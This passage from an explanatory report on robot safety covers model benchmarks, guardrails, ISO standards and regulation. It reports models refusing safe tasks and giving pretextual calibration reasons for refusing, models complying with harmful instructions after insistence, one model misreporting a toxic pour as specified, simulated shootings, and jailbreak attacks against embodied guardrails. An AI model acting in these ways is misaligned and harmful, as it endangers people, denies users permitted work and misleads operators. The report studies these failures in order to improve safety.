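With 15 cases per condition, the 95% intervals are wide. The true refusal rate while acting could be as high as 20%, and the check could miss up to one in five harmful instructions and block up to one in five harmless jobs. The study covers one model on one robot, and all three dangers are common knowledge and apparent from the instruction. Grover ran the check on images recorded before the first motion, so the study didn't test whether it would catch a danger that appears later, such as a child walking in. Grover also didn't test the obvious simpler alternative of adding a sentence about safety to the model's ordinary instructions.

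The robots' clumsiness prevented most of the harm in these trials, but it is a poor safeguard because robots are quickly becoming more capable. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) estimates that relative robot capabilities rose more than ninefold in the three months to November, after rising 2.4-fold in the preceding year.

### Answers in chat compared with actions on a robot

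*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), the largest comparison so far, tested six models on eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks, each with ordinary instructions and a danger in the scene. Each task came in six versions, ranging from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm, and every version included the information needed to spot the danger. Across all six models, the share of runs with a harmful action rose from 14% in chat to 47% on the simulated arm.

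One task involves a knife and a child's toy box. The models put the knife in the box in 4 of 240 runs when they had to give a single answer, and in 69 of 120 when they controlled the robot step by step.

Three models with downloadable weights account for the whole increase. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. The closed models showed no measurable change. Claude Fable 5.2 was between 11% and 31% in every version, and two GPT models were at or below 10%. One of those two, GPT-6 Astra, refused almost nothing in the September RoboHarm trials.

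The two studies differ in several ways that might explain this. Alt's robot has ready-made skills such as "pick" and "place" and a function for speaking to the operator, while the RoboHarm models had to work out gripper positions or joint angles. Having to work out geometry may make a model less likely to take consequences into account, but nobody has tested this directly. Alt's tests also used different tasks and were all in simulation.

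Failing to notice the danger was less of a problem here than in RoboHarm. In 73% of the harmful runs, the model flagged the hazard before acting. In one of these runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that a mixture would release toxic gas, poured it anyway and told the operator that the run sheet specified it.

The safer models had other weaknesses. Fable 5.2 followed the original harmful instruction in only 2 of 220 runs when it controlled the robot step by step, but it complied in 54 more after the operator insisted. The GPT models never gave in to insistence, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished, some of them because a simulated skill failed. They also declined 84% of tasks that had a safe solution. A buyer who looked only at refusals of harmful instructions would miss these failures.

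Some newer models did well in a more extreme test. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) put models in charge of a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the way, and in 20 of 30, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker. GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 never shot anyone. Their restraint is encouraging about violence, but it is weak evidence about whether they would notice an everyday hazard such as a power bank next to a pot of water.

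### Written rules and checkable constraints

Developers can also give a robot written rules, sometimes called a robot constitution. Google DeepMind researchers developed a way to generate such rules from data, and in 2025 released the ASIMOV benchmark to test how well models judge everyday dangers. Its questions draw on images of real scenes and on hospital injury reports. The model judges whether an action would be acceptable, without moving a robot. A good score therefore shows that a model can recognise a hazard when asked. In Grover's test, GPT-6 Astra could also recognise the hazard when asked, but it still tried to put the knife in the basket.

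RoboGuard, a guardrail for robots that language models control, turns general rules into constraints that a program can check. A language model reads the rules together with a description of the surroundings and works out what they mean there. "Keep sharp objects away from children" might become

$$\Box\,\neg\,(\text{knife released} \wedge \text{gripper over toy basket})$$

where □ means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The program compares the robot's plan with this formula and changes the plan if they conflict. The comparison is exact, but it covers only the constraints that the model wrote down. If the model doesn't realise that the basket belongs to a child, the plan passes. Geometric filters have the same weakness when their sensors miss an obstacle.

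*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails against deliberate attacks. RoboGuard initially failed to block 82% of the attacks, but only 24% led to harm, apparently because its replanning often steered the robot away from the danger. Guardrails can also interfere with harmless tasks. With AgentSpec, which interfered least, the robot completed 63.8% of safe tasks, compared with 64.8% without a guardrail.

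### RoboRisk and LEASH

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a broader test, RoboRisk, and a guardrail. RoboRisk has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm with harmless props. Some tasks give an instruction that is dangerous in itself, such as putting a phone in a bowl of water. Others give a harmless instruction in a scene where the direct route is dangerous, such as moving a cup of water to its coaster when a laptop lies between them. The rest involve an unexpected event during the run, a misleading note in the scene, or something the user mentioned earlier, such as an allergy.

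Reviewers labelled each run as harmful, as safe and successful, or as safe but incomplete. The harmful label includes near misses, such as carrying milk over a power strip without spilling any, so the rates below are not injury rates. The simulated benchmark LIBERO-Safety scores task success and violations separately, and readers can't tell from these scores how often a robot completes a task without a violation. If a policy completes 80% of its runs and avoids violations in 50%, the share that are both safe and successful could be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

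The guardrail, LEASH, gives the model 13 written safety rules and adds a second, faster model that scores proposals from 0 to 1. It checks the instruction before the task starts and each action before it runs. During longer skills, it also checks just before the gripper opens or pours. A low score blocks the step, and the main model has to find another way or stop. These are the harm rates:

| Model | Simulation | Simulation with LEASH | Physical arm | Physical arm with LEASH |
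|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Without LEASH, harm rates ranged from 9% in 276 simulated runs to 77% in 13 physical runs. Dangerous routes were the hardest category for the GPT models. GPT-6.1 Sol caused harm in 52% of the simulated runs with dangerous routes, although a detour would usually have prevented it.

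LEASH made every model safer without reducing the share of runs that were both safe and successful. The physical results are still limited because they cover only 13 tasks. Even if those tasks were a random sample of household jobs, finding no harm in any of them would be consistent with a true harm rate of up to 21%.

It is also unclear how much the checks contributed. The fast model blocked only about half of the dangerous instructions in simulation, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which were now given the rules, refused the rest. Zhu and colleagues didn't test the rules without the checks, so a page of written rules may account for much of the improvement. The rules also match the test closely. One of them forbids carrying open liquids over things that must stay dry, which is the hazard in several tasks. Dangers that the rules don't cover could be harder to catch.

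With the two stronger GPT models, LEASH added less than 2% to the average run time of about four minutes. Each check takes 1.5 to 2 seconds, which is acceptable for a robot that moves this slowly. A VLA that starts a new action chunk every half second couldn't wait that long. LEASH can check a VLA's skill before it begins, but while the skill is running, LEASH checks only gripper openings and pouring.

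Zhu and colleagues also tested two commercial robot models in simulation, without LEASH. The Dream API caused no harm, but only 28% of its runs were safe and successful. PokeBot's RoboAPI caused harm in 59% of its runs, and none of its runs were both safe and successful.

Near people, the better models had the opposite problem and sometimes refused to act. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra safely moved a blade or another hazardous object around a person's forearm in 16 of 18 runs. But on the physical robot arm, with a mannequin's hand on the table, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all declined to move a cleaver. Their stated reasons were camera accuracy and calibration, yet the same models started work at once when the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip and left the cameras unchanged.

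## Standards, certification and safety cases

A model may prevent an injury by not moving a cleaver near someone's hand, but a certifier would consider this weak protection because nobody knows how often the model would make the movement anyway. For certification, engineers instead assume that the task software will eventually command the most dangerous movement the motors can make, and they add separate functions to keep that movement from hurting anyone.

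### From a hazard to a rated function

An engineer first lists the hazards of a robot doing a particular job, and designs out as many as possible, for example by fitting weaker motors. Most of the remaining hazards need a guard or a safety function. Many machine builders use ISO 13849-1 to decide how reliable a safety function has to be. The standard sets performance levels from a, the lowest, to e. The required level depends on how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. For example, if an arm could crush a hand, and people work beside it all day but can usually step back, the safety function needs level d.

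Each level caps the rate of dangerous failures. A dangerous failure means that the function would not work if someone needed it, so it hurts nobody unless a person is in danger at the time. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, suggests a level for each function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives these examples, to which the last column adds the caps from ISO 13849-1:

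| Safety function | What it does | Suggested level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all hazardous motion when a person presses a button | c | Fewer than 3 |
| Protective stop | Ends hazardous motion when a sensor or gate switch triggers it | d | Fewer than 1 |
| Enabling device | Triggers a protective stop when a technician lets go of a switch | d | Fewer than 1 |
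| Reduced speed | Holds the robot to 250 mm a second or less | d | Fewer than 1 |

The emergency stop can have a lower level because it is a backup and works only if somebody notices the danger. Reduced speed mainly gives a technician near the robot time to step away. It is still too fast for safe contact, since the limit calculated earlier for the Franka arm hitting a face was 150 mm a second.

Nobody checks these rates by running robots until they fail, because a million hours is 114 years. Agility reports just over 65,000 total operating hours for Digit, its humanoid that moves boxes in warehouses, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Even if no safety function had failed in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 46 per million hours.

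Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of components, and use redundancy to lower it. Suppose either of two relays can cut the motor power, each sticks 10 times per million hours, and the controller tests both once a day. Both would stick between the same two tests only about 0.002 times per million hours. But if 2% of the faults come from a shared cause, such as an overheating cabinet, and disable both relays at once, they add 0.2 failures per million hours. That rate still meets level d, but it is about 80 times the rate without shared causes.

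These calculations cover hardware that fails at random. Software bugs and wrong specifications aren't random, so the standards control them through rules on how engineers write, review and test code. Neural networks fit these rules badly because nobody writes their weights line by line. A person detector that misses a child under a blanket will also probably miss that child again in the next frame. A second identical detector would make the same mistake, so adding one wouldn't help the way adding a second relay does.

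### Stopping before contact

The new ISO 10218 also takes in the rules for robots that share a workspace with people, which used to be in ISO/TS 15066. In hand-guided control, a person leads the robot by hand. Power and force limiting allows contact, but only within the pain-based limits described earlier. Speed and separation monitoring aims to prevent contact with a moving robot, by making it slow down or stop before anyone can reach it. ISO/TS 15066 gives the distance at which a stop has to begin, which in simplified form is

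$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + B + C + Z$$

Here *v_h* is the person's speed and *v_r* the robot's. *T_r* is the time the sensor and safety controller need to react, *T_s* is the time the robot needs to brake, and *B* is its braking distance. *C* allows for body parts that the sensor can't see, and *Z* for errors in the measured positions.

Take the arm from the earlier braking example, which moves at 1 metre a second and stops in 0.2 seconds and 10 cm. A laser scanner 20 cm above the floor watches the area around it, and the scanner and controller react in 0.1 seconds. Engineers usually assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. The scanner detects legs, and a person leaning forward can have a hand far ahead of their legs, so *C* is 1.12 metres by the usual rule for scanners at that height. With 10 cm for measurement errors,

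$$S = 1.6 \times 0.3 + 1 \times 0.1 + 0.10 + 1.12 + 0.10 = 1.90\ \text{m}$$

The distance is 1.90 metres whether the policy takes 150 milliseconds or five seconds to react, because the scanner's signal goes to a separate safety controller, which brakes the motors whatever the policy is commanding. If the policy had to stop the robot itself, with the 650-millisecond reaction time from the earlier example, the distance would be 3.33 metres, and nobody could guarantee that the policy would detect the person.

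This works only if a safety-rated function also limits the arm's speed. If the policy could drive the arm at 2 metres a second, the required separation would be 2.62 metres, and a stop triggered at 1.90 metres would come too late. The policy's slow reactions still matter for events other than a person entering the area, such as a cup rolling off the table.

A protective stop has to leave the robot in a safe condition. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, while a category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest. A balancing robot needs a category 1 stop. The new ISO 10218 also requires a "normal stop" for everyday use, such as at the end of a shift, and this stop shouldn't drop the load. According to IBF Solutions, the revision also changes the rules on restarting, which is when the contractor in South Korea died.

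More than half of the 1.90 metres is needed because the position of the person's hands is unknown. A company can mark out that much floor in a factory, but in a kitchen 3 metres wide, the arm would stand still almost any time somebody was in the room.

### Published standards and unfinished ones

ISO 10218 has two parts because the maker of a robot arm usually doesn't know what it will be used for. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part, treats the robot as an incomplete machine. The second part covers the finished application, including the gripper, the objects and the surrounding cell, which the company that installs the robot normally assesses. A certificate for a bare arm therefore doesn't cover the same arm holding a knife. With a general-purpose policy, the installer may not know what the arm will pick up, and then has to restrict the objects within reach or assess the most dangerous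 of them.

The first part also excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. ISO 13482 is the relevant standard for those. Its 2014 edition was written for personal care robots. The replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is a final draft in the approval phase. It covers personal and commercial service robots and addresses physical contact.

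Humanoids and other robots that fall over without power are getting their own standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It is still a committee draft, which normally has to pass at least one more ballot before publication. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body. The draft applies only to workplaces that keep the public out, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A second part, on how to install these robots for a particular job, will follow. Even after ISO 25785-1 is published, a company that wants to sell humanoids to households will have to work from the service-robot standard instead. Sárosi found a similar lag in the research literature, where few of the 121 studies dealt with standardisation.

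Guidance on AI in safety functions is also at an early stage. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, distinguishes three uses: AI inside a safety function, AI controlling equipment that a conventional safety function guards, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements that a certifier could check a robot against. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, keeps the same scope, according to BSI, the British standards body. The ISO/IEC project record shows that the comment period on the draft of part 3, which contains worked examples, closed in April 2026.

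Most robots with generative policies at work today use a vision-language-action (VLA) model to do the task and a scanner, a force limit or a fence to protect people. Engineers can certify that arrangement with methods used over the last two decades.

### European, American and Chinese rules

In the European Union, a manufacturer has to declare that a machine meets essential safety requirements before selling it. A machine that follows a standard on the EU's official list is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. IBF Solutions reports that both parts of ISO 10218:2025 joined that list on 7 September 2026, but under the old Machinery Directive. *The new European Machinery Regulation*, from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA), says the new regulation takes over on 20 January 2027, with no transitional period. Anyone selling a robot after that needs to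 check that the standard is also on the new regulation's list.

Manufacturers can do the assessment themselves for most machines, but the new regulation requires an outside assessor for six categories. Two of these concern machine learning. A European Parliament summary describes them as safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. Both categories apply only if the learning system ensures a safety function. The requirement therefore covers a person detector that triggers a protective stop and continues to learn, but not a VLA that folds towels behind a conventional protective stop, even if the VLA retrains itself every night.

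It is less clear whether a detector that the manufacturer trains, tests and then freezes must be assessed by an outside body. Manufacturers will probably argue that it need not be, because a frozen network doesn't evolve. If regulators accept that, many learned safety components will reach the market without compulsory outside assessment, although a frozen network can fail to detect a child as easily as one that is still learning.

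The AI Act would have added a second set of duties for such components, but the European Union amended it through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the amendment moves machinery to a different section of the Act's annex, so the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI no longer apply to it directly. In principle, a manufacturer won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The obligations should return through the Machinery Regulation, because Article 3 of the amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised in May that, until specific standards exist, manufacturers have to assess the risks against current technical standards and the state of science.

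American rules put more of the burden on employers. The United States adopted the new ISO text as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 (van der Hoeven, 2025, *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*). The standard is voluntary, and OSHA has no regulation specifically for robots. But OSHA can penalise an employer who leaves workers exposed to a recognised serious hazard, and inspectors can use the standard as evidence that the hazard was well known. Household robots come under consumer product law, which lets the authorities order a recall but doesn't require them to approve a robot before sale.

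China labels its mandatory national standards GB and its recommended ones GB/T. It published its industrial robot standard, GB 11291, as mandatory, basing it on earlier editions of ISO 10218. Its counterpart to the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, GB/T 36530, is only recommended. China, like America, therefore has stricter rules for robots in factories, where the adults around them are trained, than for robots in homes, where there may be young children.

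### Agility's Digit 5

Agility unveiled the fifth version of its humanoid on 15 September 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot is meant to work near people without the barriers that all earlier versions needed. Agility's business chief, Daniel Diez, gave the commercial reason that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls.

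Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the company's third-generation robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because the robot would fall if it lost contact with the controller. Agility next put a safety controller on board, separate from the main computer, and added a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard controller provides functions at performance level d. Even so, Agility kept every deployed robot behind barriers; a level d stop doesn't protect a person who comes close unless something triggers it.

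Digit 5 is supposed to supply that trigger. Sensors and a learned detector look for people, and an independent safety controller makes the robot move away, stop or sit down. The safety decisions happen on board and don't need a cloud connection, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that a supervisor can also stop the robot with a handheld pendant from FORT Robotics, and that sensors in the building can extend the robot's view.

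Sitting makes sense for Digit 5 because it weighs 129 kg. A fall that lowered its centre of mass by half a metre would release about 630 joules, four times as much as in the earlier example of a 30 kg humanoid. But Digit 5 needs power and balance control to sit down, so some of the software that keeps it upright has to be part of the safety function, or at least reliable enough that a fall while it sits down is very unlikely.

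The public evidence for each part differs a lot:

| Part of the system | What is established | What is still a claim or a goal |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer | NVIDIA gives safety ratings for the chip and its development process | Nothing about the robot follows from these |
| Onboard safety controller | Earlier Digits had one with level d functions | The rating of the new move-away and sit-down functions |
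| Learned detection of people | Agility is having it inspected | How rarely it misses someone |
| Work without barriers | Agility has shown it on video | Certification, and use at customers' sites |

NVIDIA (2026) describes the chip's hardware as compatible with SIL 2, a grade from another safety standard that permits the same failure rate as level d. At this grade, the chip will rarely make an undetected arithmetic error, but a person detector can still mistake a crouching worker for a box even when the chip runs it without error.

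Agility is using an NVIDIA-run laboratory to inspect the robot's safety software and AI components. NVIDIA describes this as a step "before final third-party certification" by a body such as TÜV Rheinland. The laboratory is accredited, but it also inspects how well customers have integrated NVIDIA's own products, so the later certificate will be more independent evidence.

Agility has made public safety claims before completing this process. In an interview for McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, the company said that the robot must first recognise a person as a person and not "a stone pillar", and that it had solved this hard problem. In November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news still described safe work near people as a development objective. Agility expects to give early customers access in the first half of 2027. To judge Agility's claim, these customers would need to know how often the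 detector misses a person, how long the robot takes to stop or sit, and how far it travels in that time.

### A safety case for a learned policy

A certificate for a safety function does not show that the whole robot is safe enough for a given place. Operators argue for that in a safety case. They state what could go wrong, argue that the risk is acceptable, and give evidence for each step so that critics can challenge specific steps. Britain required a safety case for every offshore oil platform after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988.

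Take a two-armed robot on a fixed base that clears tables in a staff canteen. A VLA chooses its movements, and a rated scanner, speed limit and force limit surround it. The core of a safety case could look like this:

| Hazard | Independent limit | What still rests on the policy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arm hits someone who walks up | Rated stop and speed limit | Nothing, if the scanner covers every approach | Failure-rate calculation, measured stopping distance |
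| An arm traps a hand | Rated force limit | Nothing, if the gripper and its load are blunt | Force measurements at the worst points |
| Someone gets cut on a knife in the gripper | Stop before contact, but not once the person is within reach | Leaving knives alone | Staged trials with knives on the table |
| Hot soup spills | None | Holding the bowl level | Trials, with an upper bound on the spill rate |
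| Cleaning fluid ends up beside food | None | Recognising the danger | Staged scenes and instructions |

The evidence for the first two rows stays valid when the company retrains the policy, because the limits hold whatever the policy commands. The last three rows need new trials after every retraining, and their evidence is far weaker. After 300 trials without a spill, the company can put the spill rate below 1%, which could still mean nearly two spills a day in a canteen that serves 200 bowls of soup daily. The company would do better to keep the robot away from hot soup, which removes that row. Much of the work in a safety case is narrowing the robot's job in this way until no rows with weak evidence remain.

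In their July 2026 survey, *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues argue that engineers should examine a robot across its whole life, from research and design through data collection, training and integration to monitoring after release. They reason that an error in one stage changes what the next stage has to work with. In the canteen, the design team might approve the force limit assuming that the robot carries only plates and cups. A year later, another team might add demonstrations of clearing cutlery to the training data. The new policy and the force limit would both work as intended, but the robot could now press a steak knife against someone's arm. Engineers would catch this if the safety case recorded "the load is blunt" as an assumption and somebody checked it whenever the training data changed.

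A driverless taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian along the street. Its perception software had misclassified the situation, and the planner pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. Because a normally cautious action like pulling over can cause harm, a safety case has to justify the robot's fallback behaviour as carefully as its normal behaviour, and identify the situations in which stopping, retreating or sitting down would make things worse.

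Yang and colleagues count functional safety certification among the requirements with no precedent in purely digital AI, whereas monitoring carries over with changes. Agility Robotics proposes two principles for AI in safety functions that would fit into a safety case. The first is to measure how often the model fails and why, and the second is to keep checking it after release for new conditions and for drift in its performance. The second matters because the assumptions behind the trials can go out of date even if the software hasn't changed, for instance when the canteen buys transparent cups.

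### Whether AI belongs inside a safety function

Some safety specialists want to keep AI out of safety functions. In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), Michael Bearman accepts that AI can make warehouses more efficient but opposes making it responsible for protecting people. On this view, a robot's AI can be of any sophistication, provided that a separate, simpler system can stop the robot.

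NVIDIA, by contrast, argues that traditional safety systems were built for structured spaces and are inadequate once robots leave their cages, so safety systems have to use AI too. NVIDIA sells the computers for this, but the separation distance supports part of its argument. A system that could locate a person's hands could drop the 1.12-metre reach allowance, and the canteen arm could keep working until someone was 78 cm away. Safety is even harder to achieve in homes. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who points to children, pets, clutter and half-hidden objects under changing light. A laser scanner can't distinguish a child from a chair, so it would have to stop the robot for both.

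The dispute is largely about whether anyone can show that a learned detector fails rarely enough. Suppose people approach a robot four times an hour, and the detector misses one approach in 1,000. That is 4,000 misses per million hours, while level d permits less than one dangerous failure. Not every miss is a dangerous failure, because the missed person isn't always in the robot's path. But a rate of one miss per million hours would mean missing only one approach in 4 million, and showing this by testing alone would take about 12 million varied approaches without a miss. No robot maker is known to have done this. Driverless car companies have collected data on that scale, and Cass estimates that humanoid makers are about a decade behind them in the infrastructure for collecting it.

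Conventional sensors are less reliable than their ratings suggest, though. A laser scanner's rating covers faults in the scanner, but not the case where a working scanner misses a person who is leaning over a counter with no part of the body at beam height. An installer can study the room and add a guard or a second scanner, which is practical in a factory but not in every home, because furniture gets moved. Comparing a learned detector's misses with a scanner's hardware faults therefore slightly overstates the scanner's advantage.

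A compromise is possible if engineers consider what the AI has the authority to do. A learned detector that can only add stops, on top of a rated scanner, leaves people at least as well protected as before, as long as stopping is safe. That is no longer assured when the AI can switch a protection off, as in an automated trailer-loading forklift that NVIDIA describes. The forklift's onboard safety system keeps mistaking the trailer's walls for obstacles, so cameras in the building check that nobody is in the loading area and then mute the onboard system. A separate monitor restores the onboard protection if it detects dim light, blocked cameras or other unfamiliar input. If the cameras miss a worker in good light, the monitor may detect nothing unusual, and the forklift keeps driving with its onboard protection muted. TÜV Rheinland has inspected this design as a concept, which is less than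 certifying a working installation.

Digit 5 is one of the harder cases because its learned detector replaces a fence. A warehouse company can instead keep the fence, or fit rated scanners and accept more stops. In a home, the main alternative to learned detection is a robot so light, slow and soft that it can bump into anyone without injuring them. Such a robot can meet the existing force limits, at least while its gripper is empty, but customers may not want to wait for a robot as slow as those limits require.
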